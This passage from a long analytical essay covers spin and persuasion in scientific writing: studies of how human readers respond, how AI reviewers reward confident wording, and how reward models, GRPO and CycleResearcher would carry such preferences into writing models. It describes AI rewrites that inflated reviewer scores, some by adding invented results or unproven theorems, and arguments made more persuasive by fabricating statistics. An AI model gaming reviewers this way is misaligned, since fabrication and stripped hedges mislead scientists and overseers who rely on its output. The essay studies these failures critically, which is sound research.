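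Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, varied the spin and the p-value separately. They wrote four abstracts of an invented trial comparing two invented drugs, Naranex and Bulofil, for chronic low back pain. In all four, patients' disability fell by 1.31 points more with Naranex, on a 24-point scale. The p-value for this difference was 0.04 in two abstracts and 0.06, just missing significance, in the other two. One abstract in each pair had spin, in the form of a title saying that Naranex improved patients' condition, phrases such as "much better", and favourable results for subgroups.

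The 297 people who finished the study were mostly health students in France. They rated the statement that Naranex is better than Bulofil from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). When the result was not significant, the median rating was 1 without spin and 6 with it. When the result was significant, the median was 7 with or without spin. Jankowski and colleagues conclude that spin did not appear to matter for significant results, but ratings already at the top of the scale had no room to rise. The large effect for the nonsignificant result fits the idea that omission matters most, because the unspun abstract stated that there was no statistically significant difference and the spun one left this out. All four versions came from a single abstract, so the size of the effect may not carry over to others.

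Patients also seem easier to persuade than researchers. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) recruited 900 people, nearly all patients, from an online health community. Each read one of 30 news stories about a drug study, with or without spin, and rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Spin raised the average rating from 5.8 to 7.5 for laboratory and animal studies, from 5.8 to 7.6 for early trials without randomisation, and from 4.9 to 7.2 for later randomised trials. These differences are two to three times the difference in SPIIN.

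Two features of the design probably made the effects larger. The researchers started from widely shared stories and, where several covered the same study, chose the one with the most spin. They also added warnings to the unspun versions, such as that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients. The experiment therefore compared spin with careful journalism, and a story with neither spin nor warnings might have fallen in between. Boutron and colleagues suggest other reasons why the effects were larger than in SPIIN, including that SPIIN's readers knew more about trials and that abstracts give more of the data.

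### Approval, memory and understanding

A text can change a decision without readers noticing any attempt to persuade them. Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024) measured changes in decisions and perceived persuasion separately in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* They gave 1,309 British adults the same facts about a fictional drug, BenoZenad, as either a bulleted list or a story. In the story, the narrator looks into the drug for a friend who has the disease. The researchers wanted the story to be more engaging and memorable than the list without pushing readers in either direction.

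| Measure | List | Story | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for licensing the drug, 0 to 100 | 63.1 | 58.4 | <0.001 |
| Perceived intent to persuade, 0 to 100 | 39.7 | 38.5 | 0.24 |
| Recall, out of 10 | 5.55 | 5.80 | 0.040 |
| Comprehension with the text in view, out of 5 | 3.01 | 3.06 | 0.48 |
| Engagement, 1 to 7 | 4.48 | 4.65 | 0.033 |

The story lowered approval by nearly five points, even though there was no detectable difference in how much intent to persuade its readers and the list's readers saw. A follow-up test could not establish that perceived intent was the same in both groups. All the differences were small, and the largest in the table, for approval, was 0.18 standard deviations.

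Both groups rated the drug's benefits about equally, but readers of the story rated its risks higher than readers of the list did (63.7 versus 58.8). Freeman and colleagues attribute this to one sentence. The story listed blindness among the serious side effects, whereas the list mentioned a "significant difference in the risk of blindness", which some readers may not have understood as a side effect. Both versions gave the same figures, 2% with BenoZenad and 0.5% with the older drug.

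The paper's recall test counts against this explanation. 34.4% of the story's readers wrongly answered that neither drug had caused blindness, compared with 27.5% of the list's readers. Unless the paper has swapped these figures, the story did not make blindness easier to remember. The story's more emotional language, which readers did notice, could be the cause instead.

The approval score alone would have shown that the story persuaded people against the drug, but not that they remembered slightly more of the facts or that they understood the text no better when they had it in front of them.

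### How broadly readers take a claim

Readers can also form different beliefs from the same sentence because they take it to cover different people. "Statins reduce the risk of heart attacks" is a generic, a present-tense claim about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most". Generics are one of the broad forms that Peters and Chin-Yee found in AI summaries. A later study, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), tested how people read them.

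One study took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine and worded each in three ways: as a generic, in the past tense ("statins reduced...") and hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". 192 laypeople, defined as people with no more than an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with higher degrees rated each conclusion on five-point scales for how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to follow it up.

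Across all groups, people thought the generics applied more widely than the past-tense versions (by 0.36 points) and the hedged ones (by 0.30). Yet they found the past tense slightly more credible than the generic, by 0.05 points. Hedging lowered credibility by 0.14 points. An author who drops the past tense to sound more convincing may therefore make a claim seem broader without making it more credible.

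Psychologists and biomedical researchers interpreted the generics more narrowly than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points, and found them less credible. Experts in other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, but there were only 39 of them. Peters and colleagues conclude that knowledge of a field's own problems makes people wary of sweeping claims. They also warn that switching to the past tense may not solve the problem, because laypeople read past-tense claims much more broadly than these specialists did. The public can therefore read a sentence as a claim about everyone even when the scientist who wrote it considers it suitably limited.

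Peters and colleagues also put the same questions to two language models from 2025, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. The models rated the generics as more widely applicable than laypeople did, and as far more credible, by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek. A developer who used such ratings in place of human ones would probably overestimate how much people trust broad claims. (Whether spin sways AI reviewers is a separate question.)

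All these ratings are of single sentences, presented without the papers they came from. A high breadth score for a generic sentence may mean that the rater believes the finding applies to everyone, or only that the rater recognises that the sentence is worded that way. The study can't show why the groups differ, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be psychologists.

### Asking readers what persuades them

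Asking people how persuasive a text is is much easier than measuring what it does to them. Thomas, Masthoff and Oren (2019), in *Can I Influence You?*, give three reasons why researchers often settle for perceived persuasiveness: tracking real behaviour, such as what people eat, takes a lot of effort; other influences also affect that behaviour; and withholding a helpful message from a comparison group can be unethical.

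They found 15 papers that measured perceived persuasiveness or something close to it, mostly with questions nobody had validated, and built a questionnaire from them. In a first study, 92 people rated messages about healthy eating on 30 candidate statements. The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose ratings tend to rise and fall together, and discarded those that fitted no group cleanly. Nine statements remained, three in each of three groups:

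- Effectiveness, such as "This message will cause changes in my behavior."
- Quality, such as "This message is trustworthy."
- Capability, such as "This message has the potential to influence user behavior."

People rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the overall score is the average of the scores for the three groups of statements. In a second study, 134 people rated messages about email security, and the same three groups fitted their ratings acceptably.

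Thomas and colleagues call the scale validated, meaning that its statements relate to one another as intended in two subject areas. They didn't check whether people who gave a message a high score went on to eat better or open fewer suspicious attachments. Scores also depended on the subject. Of five message types, those that appealed to a commitment the reader had made scored highest for healthy eating (4.68) but lowest for email security (3.84). A developer therefore couldn't assume that a style that scores well in one field will score well in another.

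What people say about persuasion can also conflict with how they react to it. In Peters and colleagues' study, 64% of the people who chose a wording for reporting a result preferred "this study suggests", yet hedged claims got lower credibility ratings than generic claims. The conflict may be partly an artefact, because a third of the hedged claims used "might", which many people disliked. In Kerr and colleagues' experiment, readers trusted the persuasive text about nuclear power less but supported the plant more.

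Neither of these studies directly compared ratings of persuasiveness with changes of mind. *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness* (2018), by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe, reviews studies that did. In those studies, the message people rated as more persuasive actually persuaded more only slightly more often than chance would predict. Defenders of such ratings point out that people who call a message persuasive also tend to agree with it more.

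Persuasiveness ratings can correlate with changes in readers' views and still favor the less persuasive text. Suppose half the readers of abstract A rate it 4 and shift their views by 6 points, while the other half rate it 6 and shift by 12. Half the readers of abstract B rate it 5 and shift by 3, while the other half rate it 7 and shift by 9. Across all readers, ratings and shifts have a correlation of 0.6. But B has a higher average rating than A (6 against 5) and a smaller average shift (6 against 9), so someone who used the ratings to choose the more persuasive abstract would pick the wrong one. Training a writing model depends on this kind of choice between texts, so a correlation across readers is not enough to justify using ratings as a reward for changing minds.

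### Scoring arguments written by AI

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024) is an early example of scoring AI-written text by how much it changes readers' beliefs. The company's researchers wrote 56 claims about issues on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated their support again. Either another participant or one of Anthropic's Claude models had written the argument. Three people read each argument, and its score was the average change in their ratings.

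Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class. The highest-scoring model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the human writers, who were not persuasion experts but could win a bonus for the most persuasive work. Most participants changed their rating by one point or not at all.

As a control, the researchers had a model argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found an average shift close to zero. This suggests that careless answering did not produce the other shifts. It doesn't rule out that participants said they had changed their minds to be helpful, a possibility Anthropic acknowledges. People may go along with an argument about space ethics but not one about ice. A control group that rated the same 56 claims after reading something irrelevant would have been more informative.

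Three readers per argument may be enough to compare models, because the errors average out over many arguments, but too few to score a single argument. If individual shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of three has a standard error of 0.58, which is more than half the distance that most participants moved. Estimating one argument's effect to within 0.2 points, with 95% confidence, would take about 96 readers. A developer who rewarded each draft for belief shift would need that many readers per draft, or a reward model to predict their answers. Anthropic tried using its models in place of the readers, but the models' scores did not correlate well with people's.

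The researchers also varied the prompts. They asked the models to use logical reasoning, to use the techniques of an expert persuasive writer, or to make a case that would win over sceptics. A fourth prompt, which allowed the models to make up facts, statistics and sources, produced the most persuasive arguments overall. Larger experiments on political persuasion have since examined the link between persuasion and accuracy.

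### Whether readers moved to the right place

Belief shift measures how much readers' beliefs change, regardless of whether the change is warranted, so invented statistics raise a text's score whenever they persuade readers. A fact-checker could catch the fabrication, but when the numbers are accurate, it can be hard to tell which readers ended up closer to the evidence.

The Naranex abstracts show the difficulty. Without spin, the median reader rated "Naranex is better than Bulofil" at 1 when the p-value was 0.06 and at 7 when it was 0.04, although the evidence was almost the same. For someone with no earlier opinion of the drugs, the chance that Naranex is at least slightly better is roughly one minus half the p-value, or 97% in the first case and 98% in the second. The readers who answered 1 seem to have taken "no statistically significant difference" to mean "no difference". If "better"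 means at least slightly better, the spun abstract, with its median rating of 6, left readers closer to the truth than the honest one did.

But "better" could also mean better by a worthwhile amount. If that is at least 2 points on the 24-point scale, the same approximation gives a chance of about 17% when p is 0.06 and 14% when it is 0.04. By this meaning, the readers who answered 1 are closer to correct, and those who answered 6 or 7 are badly wrong. Jankowski and colleagues chose the word "better" to capture readers' intuitive feeling, so their question doesn't specify which meaning to use.

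In the back-pain example, the question was whether drug X relieves pain noticeably. The upper end of the trial's 95% confidence interval for the extra relief is 5.5 points on a 100-point scale. If noticeable relief means an average of at least 10 points, readers' belief in the claim should fall almost to zero. Readers of the cautious abstract lowered their belief only from 50 to 30, which was still far too optimistic. To reward accurate belief, a developer would have to choose such a threshold for every claim and work out from the full results how strongly readers should believe it.

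## AI reviewers as judges of scientific writing

Testing one draft on human readers can take about a hundred people, which is far too many for a routine training reward. An AI reviewer is far cheaper. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, published in August 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues paid about $8,600 for 42,396 reviews of full papers, or roughly 20 cents each. A million scores at that price would cost about $200,000, which a company that trains language models can easily afford. A writing model trained on such scores will learn to do whatever raises them, including making changes unrelated to the science.

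### Agreement with human reviewers

AI scores carry some information about a paper's quality, but estimates of how much vary widely. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The correlation between a model's score and a single human reviewer's score was only 0.15. The correlation between two human reviewers of the same paper was similarly low, at 0.14 in this sample and 0.18 across the whole conference. The two models' scores were much more strongly correlated with each other, at 0.49.

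Li, Wang and colleagues found rank correlations between AI and human scores of 0.40 to 0.62, depending on the model and its instructions. They compared each AI score with the average of a paper's human scores, which removes noise. With four human reviewers per paper, averaging would raise a correlation of 0.15 to about 0.25. They also chose papers evenly from across the range of human ratings, so their sample contained a larger share of clearly strong and clearly weak papers than a random sample would.

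Human and AI reviews can also be compared by how well their scores match acceptance decisions. Many ICLR 2026 reviewers seem to have submitted reviews written by AI, which Baumann and colleagues identified with a detector. For 8,015 papers with both kinds of review, the average human score ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. Part of this gap arises because papers usually had more human scores to average. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the figures were 80% and 75%.

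AI reviewers also tend to give papers higher scores than people do. Under ordinary reviewing instructions, all five models in Li, Wang and colleagues' study did so, by 0.4 to 2.9 points on a ten-point scale. Higher scores alone would do little harm in training, which compares drafts with one another. Sensitivity to wording matters more because it can change which draft scores higher.

### Twelve rewrites of each paper

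Li, Wang and colleagues measured this sensitivity on 120 anonymised ICLR 2026 submissions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper in full along six dimensions of rhetoric, once in each direction. That made 2,880 rewrites, and another 1,200 combined several changes or repeated them. Five AI reviewers then scored the papers under two sets of instructions. The strict set barred them from rewarding presentation unless it changed their scientific assessment.

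The table shows the average change in a paper's overall rating compared with the original, across both rewriting models, all five reviewers and both sets of instructions.

| Dimension | Stronger version | Change | Weaker version | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | Emphasises favourable comparisons | +0.29 | Plays them down | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance | Asserts claims and novelty | +0.19 | States them cautiously | −0.35 | 0.54 |
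| Scope | Frames claims broadly | +0.14 | Ties claims to the settings tested | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | Signposts them | +0.19 | Works them into the narrative | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | More formal | +0.14 | Plainer | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | More complex | +0.02 | Simpler | +0.01 | 0.01 |

The gap is the most useful column because a language model rewrote both versions, so any effect of the rewriting itself cancels out. Even a gap of half a point on a ten-point scale matters, because many papers are close to the threshold between acceptance and rejection. The share of reviews with a rating of 6 (weak accept) or more differed by 13 percentage points between the two evidence framings, 12 between the novelty framings and 9 between the scope framings.

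For novelty and scope, most of the gap comes from a penalty for caution. Limiting a claim to the settings tested lowers the score about twice as much as broadening it raises the score. Training a writing model on these scores would reward it for dropping such limits, which is one of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee found in AI summaries.

The strict instructions did not stop evidence framing from affecting the AI reviewers' ratings. They lowered the average rating of the rewritten papers from 6.30 to 4.93 and left the ranking of papers mostly unchanged. The gap for evidence framing was 0.72 under the strict instructions and 0.46 under the standard ones, but the reviewers differed too much for this to show that strictness widens the gap.

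### Reviewers, starting scores and repeated rewriting

The averages hide large differences between reviewers. Under the standard instructions, GPT-5 mini's ratings rose by 0.67 when Opus 4.8 emphasised the evidence, while Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 0.04. Sonnet 5 rated most rewrites lower than the originals, whatever their direction, but it lowered its ratings less for GPT-5.5's rewrites that emphasised the evidence (−0.31) than for those that played it down (−0.44). The reviewers mostly agreed on which of two opposite versions was better, even when they disagreed about whether either improved on the original.

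The effect of a rewrite also depended on the original's score. Under the standard instructions, papers that an AI reviewer had first rated from 1 to 3 gained 1.05 points on average when a rewrite emphasised the evidence, while those first rated from 8 to 10 lost 0.19.

Some of this pattern probably has nothing to do with rhetoric. AI scores vary from one reading to the next, so a paper with a very low score has often been unlucky and would tend to score higher on a second reading even if nobody changed it, an effect called regression to the mean. Papers near the top of the scale also have little room to rise. Human ratings provide a check because random variation in the AI's scores doesn't affect them. When Li, Wang and colleagues grouped the papers by human rating instead, weak papers did not consistently gain more than strong ones, as we would expect if chance and the limits of the scale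 produced much of the pattern.

Repeated rewriting brought diminishing gains. When Opus 4.8 made all six stronger changes at once, ratings rose by 0.29 under the standard instructions and 0.46 under the strict ones. A second pass over the rewritten paper raised the total gains to 0.41 and 0.62, and a third added little. GPT-5.5's combined rewrites raised ratings by only 0.02 and 0.05 after one pass, and by 0.08 and 0.15 after three. Giving the rewriting model a review of its first attempt did not help, since a second pass without the review did slightly better on average.

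Training might achieve more than these figures show. The rewriting models only followed the same instructions again, and nobody selected the best-scoring drafts and built on them, as training in effect does. Li, Wang and colleagues cite other 2026 studies in which programs searched for rewrites that scored well and raised AI scores substantially.

It is also uncertain how much of the scientific content the rewrites preserved. The rewriting models had instructions to preserve methods, numbers and findings, but the automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, equations, code and links to figures. A rewrite could therefore pass these checks even if it made a claim stronger than the evidence supports.

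In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword single claims from papers. Four researchers compared 282 of the rewordings with the originals and judged that 82% kept their meaning. Among those written to appeal to reviewers, only 74.5% did. The researchers often disagreed about which claims had changed, so these figures are rough. If full-paper rewrites are similar, altered claims could explain part of the gaps in the table.

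### Rewriting for a higher score

Baumann and colleagues had AI models rewrite 60 papers to raise their scores from AI reviewers, a practice they call "paper laundering". The rewriting model received each paper with an AI review and revised the paper without human oversight or new experiments. The study covered 24 conditions, combining four sets of instructions, two rewriting models and three reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and the rise was statistically significant in nearly every condition. Rewriting a paper cost about 25 cents.

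The 0.45 gain may not come from wording alone. Baumann and colleagues inspected five rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures and another had gained a theorem without a proof. Five papers chosen for their large gains can't establish how common such fabrication is or whether it caused the gains, but a paper's score can evidently rise by a point or more when the rewrite adds made-up results. A rewrite that preserves content should not add figures or theorems, so the 0.45 is a poor estimate of the effect of style. It may be a better guide to what a writing model would do if its reward came only from AI reviewers.

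The papers also became more alike. Baumann and colleagues converted each abstract and introduction into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then compared the lists across papers. Average similarity rose from 0.497 to 0.529, or about 6.5%, on a scale where 1 means identical. They report 6,903 pairs, but 60 papers make only 1,770, so the analysis may have included more than one version of each paper. They warn that scientific writing could converge on whatever style AI reviewers reward. But their experiment can't show that the reviewers caused the increase, because any language model that rewrites 60 papers will make them sound more like its own prose. Either way, training every writer on the same few reviewers would probably reduce variety.

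### The penalty for hedging

*Style Over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of confident wording in a larger experiment. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them accepted, and six AI reviewers scored every version separately. The table shows the percentage of papers for which each version scored higher, and the percentage for which only one version reached the acceptance threshold of 4.5.

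| Reviewer | Confident higher | Cautious higher | Tie | Only confident accepted | Only cautious accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 8 | 72 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 6 | 54 | 21.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 27 | 37 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 52 | 9 | 39 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36 | 10 | 55 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 55 | 19 | 26 | 19.6 | 7.9 |

All six reviewers favoured the confident versions, by ratios from 1.3 to 7. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL hardly ever changed a decision, but only because they gave nearly every paper a high score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference and also agreed best with human scores, so agreement with human scores doesn't rule out this bias.

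The reviewers' preference for confident writing is mainly a penalty for hedging. The originals contained 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "appears to", per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8, and the cautious versions 13.6, so the cautious versions departed much further from the originals. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions significantly lower than the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. In a follow-up with three of the reviewers, adding hedges to confident versions lowered scores every time, but adding emphatic words to cautious versions did not reliably raise them. A writing model trained on these scores would therefore gain more from removing hedges than from adding words like "groundbreaking", and a count of promotional words would not detect that the hedges were gone.

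The rewrites in Baumann and colleagues' study seem to contradict this, since they added 178 hedging words for every 100 they removed and scores still rose. But the rewrites responded to specific criticisms and changed many other things at the same time. A hedge that answers an objection may have a different effect from hedges scattered through a paper.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found little sign of bias against non-native English. They also had Opus 5 write grammatical versions with features typical of native or non-native academic writing, and none of the six reviewers showed a significant preference. To check that the test could detect such a bias, they told three reviewers to put substantial weight on linguistic style. All three then favoured the native versions, GPT-5.5 by a ratio of 6.8.

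They also had GPT-5.5 review the same papers ten times each, and its scores for a paper had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The difference between two single reviews would then have a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is more than the largest overall gap between opposite rewrites in Li, Wang and colleagues' study (0.59, for evidence framing). One comparison between two drafts is therefore mostly noise. Training averages over thousands of comparisons, so the noise would largely cancel out, but a consistent preference for confident wording would remain.

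### Clarity or rhetoric

Some of the higher ratings may be deserved, since reviewers should reward clarity. A paper with nearly fourteen hedges per thousand words may also be tiresome to read.

But clarity doesn't seem to explain most of the effect. In Li, Wang and colleagues' study, making the vocabulary and syntax simpler or more complex barely affected ratings. The overall rating also moved more closely with the scores for contribution and soundness than with the score for presentation. If reviewers had only been rewarding clearer prose, the presentation score should have moved most. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that reviewers praised the presentation of confident versions more often, but this praise was almost unrelated to whether the overall rating rose. Reviewers also commented more favourably on the methods and theory in these versions, although the rewrites were supposed to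 leave both unchanged.

A stronger defence is that an author's confidence can be evidence about the results. Authors know about failed experiments and fragile results that never reach the paper, so a reviewer who takes a hedge seriously may be responding to a real doubt. This works only as long as authors choose their words according to what they know. If a system picks whatever wording scores well, its confident tone carries no information about the results.

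### Comparison with human readers

Wording can also influence human reviewers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite two studies of this effect. In a 2020 experiment, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues found preliminary evidence that academics rate an abstract lower when its English sounds non-native. A simulated peer review from 2024 found a modest association between writing style and recommendations to publish. But Qiu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the boldness of ICLR abstracts and their human review scores. None of these studies gave people and models the same test.

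Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, tested whether spin in medical abstracts affects language models' ratings. They reused the 30 pairs of cancer-trial abstracts from the SPIIN trial, in which spin raised clinicians' ratings of a treatment's benefit by 0.71 points out of 10. When they asked 22 language models the same question, spin raised the ratings by an average of 3.38 points, and every model's ratings rose more than the clinicians' had.

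Models that were good at recognising spin were still swayed by it. On average, the models correctly said whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time. Yet even those that were right more than 80% of the time were more susceptible to spin than the clinicians. Prompting the models to use this ability helped. When Yun and colleagues asked for a judgement about spin and a rating of the treatment in the same prompt, the average effect of spin fell to 1.14 points. Giving the models the correct answer about spin reduced it only to 1.94.

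Spin had a smaller effect outside cancer research. It raised ratings by 1.99 points for 150 abstracts on orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity, but GPT-4o had written the unspun versions and no human readers took part. Spin in the cancer abstracts also affected ratings of plain-language summaries written by the 22 models. Three models rated the treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract.

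Readers should rate the spun and unspun abstracts somewhat differently, because the two often give different information. In one pair, the unspun abstract reported no significant difference in the main result, while the spun one concluded from a subgroup that the benefit was clinically meaningful. GPT-4o Mini rated the treatment's benefit at 3 from the unspun abstract and 7 from the spun one. Clinicians saw the same differences between abstracts, but their ratings changed much less. Comparing raw points also assumes that models and clinicians use the scale in the same way.

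Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. The clinicians were judging a treatment from an abstract, which is a different task from reviewing a full paper. The comparison is still good reason to doubt that AI reviewers are automatically more objective than people, but it doesn't show how large the difference is in peer review today.

Baumann and colleagues also argue that one way of rewriting can raise scores from many AI reviewers, because AI reviewers make more similar errors than human reviewers do. Human reviewers have different biases, so their errors partly cancel out, and a trick that works on one may fail on another. This argument holds even if people and models are equally easy to sway. The higher correlation between AI scores fits it, although two models can also agree because both are right. The disagreements in Li, Wang and colleagues' study suggest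 that a mixed panel of models would help somewhat, but it would not remove a preference that all its members share, such as the one for confident wording.

### Checking one claim at a time

AI judgements are steadier when the question is narrower. Wu and colleagues gave 11 models a single claim and a table or figure from a paper, and asked whether the evidence supported the claim. Rewording the claim caused no significant drop in accuracy for most of the models, even when the new wording was meant to impress reviewers.

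Hedging still had an effect, but in the opposite direction from its effect on review scores. Cautious wording made all 11 models more likely to call a claim supported, by 2 to 6 percentage points when the evidence supported it and by 2 to 9 when it did not. The increase for supported claims is reasonable, because a hedged claim asserts less and needs less evidence. The increase for unsupported claims means a writer could sometimes get a false claim past the check by softening it.

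The models were fairly small, and a judge's stability matters little if it can't distinguish supported claims from refuted ones. The smallest InternVL3 model barely did, giving supported claims an average probability of 84% and refuted ones 81%. The larger models did much better. Gemma 4 31B, for example, gave supported claims 92% and refuted ones 32%.

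## Training systems on review scores and citations

Researchers have used citations and AI review scores to train or steer systems that write scientific text. They first have to convert either signal into a reward, a number for each draft. The mathematics of that conversion explains how a slight preference among reviewers can become a strong tendency in a writing model.

### From preferences to a reward

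A reward model, as described earlier, learns from pairs of texts and a record of which one people preferred. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is large when the model's scores contradict the record. For one pair, the usual loss is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the preferred text, r_l is the score of the other, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The σ term is the Bradley–Terry probability, introduced earlier, that people would make the choice they made. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.31 when the preferred text leads by one point, and 1.31 when it trails by one point. Each training step pushes r_w up and r_l down in proportion to 1 − σ(r_w − r_l). This factor is 0.73 for a pair the model ranks wrongly by one point and 0.27 for a pair it ranks correctly by one point.

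The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a reward model trained this way can rank two abstracts without indicating whether either is acceptable.

The record also leaves out people's reasons. Suppose reviewers preferred a spun abstract to a cautious one in 55% of pairs. The average loss over those pairs is lowest when σ(lead) = 0.55, where the lead is the spun abstract's score minus the cautious one's. The reward model will therefore learn to score spun abstracts about log(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher, whether the reviewers liked the clearer prose or failed to notice that an outcome was missing.

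### Four drafts of one abstract

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a common form of the reinforcement learning described earlier, which compares each draft with others written from the same prompt. It turns each draft's score into an advantage:

advantage = (draft's score − group's average) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the model writes four abstracts of the back-pain trial, and a reviewer scores them 5, 6, 6 and 7. The average is 6 and the standard deviation is 0.71.

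| Draft | Score | Advantage | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious abstract | 5 | −1.4 | Becomes less likely |
| Cautious, but shorter | 6 | 0 | No push either way |
| Cautious, but in plainer words | 6 | 0 | No push either way |
| Spun abstract | 7 | +1.4 | Becomes more likely |

The algorithm applies the advantage to the whole draft, so every word of the spun abstract becomes slightly more likely, "300 adults" as much as "novel". A single update therefore teaches the model very little about spin. Over thousands of trials, harmless phrases appear in both high- and low-scoring drafts, so the increases and decreases in their probability cancel out. Features that regularly distinguish the high-scoring drafts keep becoming more likely. If the draft that omits the main outcome usually gets the 7, the model learns to omit main outcomes.

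Because drafts are compared only within the group, the model can learn only from differences between its own drafts. If all four abstracts had left out the pain result, the scores would give the model no incentive to include it. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Scores of 5.9, 6.0, 6.0 and 6.1 produce the same advantages as 5, 6, 6 and 7, so when the drafts are otherwise equally good, a reviewer's slight preference for confident wording can affect training as much as a strong one.

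GRPO stops rewarding an increase in a draft's probability beyond a set limit, typically around 20% per update, and subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The penalty may still allow a lot of drift. Suppose a developer maximises the average reward minus β times the penalty, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. The best model's odds of writing one kind of draft rather than another are then the original model's odds multiplied by e^(lead/β). If β is 0.1, the lead of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A model that used to write spun abstracts half the time would write them 88% of the time, although reviewers preferred them in only 55% of pairs.

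### A paper writer trained on simulated reviews

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write whole machine-learning papers, using a simulated reviewer's scores as the reward. Their models are now old, but the study is a clear example of training on review scores.

They first trained the reviewer model on human reviews of 4,189 papers submitted to ICLR 2024. It reads a paper, writes several reviews, starting with the harshest, and averages their overall scores on a scale from 1 to 10. On papers it had not seen, its score differed from the average of the other human reviewers by 0.92 points, compared with 1.16 for a single human reviewer. The comparison favours the model because averaging several simulated opinions makes its score less noisy.

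The writer, also called CycleResearcher, learned from 12,696 accepted papers to turn a list of references and their abstracts into a full paper. Weng and colleagues then gave it 4,152 new reference lists. In each training round it wrote three papers for each list it received, the simulated reviewer scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. A method called SimPO used the pairs to update the writer's weights (its parameters). Its loss is

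loss = −log σ(β × L_best − β × L_worst − γ)

L is the average log-probability that the writer assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) of a paper. This is the same pairwise loss, but it uses the writer's own probability of producing the paper instead of a reward model's score. Lowering the loss makes the better-scoring paper more likely relative to the other, and γ sets the target margin. SimPO has no penalty for drifting from the original model, but Weng and colleagues added a term that keeps the absolute probability of the better paper high. Without that term, the writer began to repeat itself and its scores fell.

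To save time, Weng and colleagues had the writer invent all its experimental results. The reward therefore could not depend on whether a result was true, only on how the simulated reviewer responded to it. Of three papers, the one with the most impressive numbers may often have scored highest, so training may have rewarded the writer for inventing impressive results. Weng and colleagues disclose that the results were invented and warn against using the system to write real papers.

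The simulated reviewer gave papers from the smallest version of the writer an average score of 5.36. Preprints, which people posted online without waiting for peer review, averaged 5.24, and accepted conference papers averaged 5.69. The same writer scored 5.12 without training on review scores, so that training added only 0.24 points. Generating 100 papers and keeping the best raised the average to about 7.02 without changing the weights.

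Three experts in language processing then rated some of these selected papers, along with papers by AI Scientist, an earlier system that runs its own experiments and writes them up by prompting commercial models.

| Papers | Simulated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted at conferences | 5.69 | 6.4 |
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher, best of 100 | 7.02 | 4.8 |

The simulated reviewer rated the selected papers 1.3 points above accepted papers, while people rated them 1.6 points below. The rows may not cover exactly the same papers in both columns, and the human score for accepted papers comes from ordinary ICLR reviewers. The three experts may have been stricter, because Weng and colleagues asked them to examine the methods critically. But strictness doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, because the experts rated AI Scientist's papers about 0.7 points lower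 than the simulated reviewer did, and CycleResearcher's 2.2 points lower.

Selection probably explains much of the remaining 1.5 points. The paper with the highest of 100 scores tends to be both better than the others and overrated by the reviewer. The more drafts a developer generates, the more overrating contributes to the top score.

### A second judge with similar training

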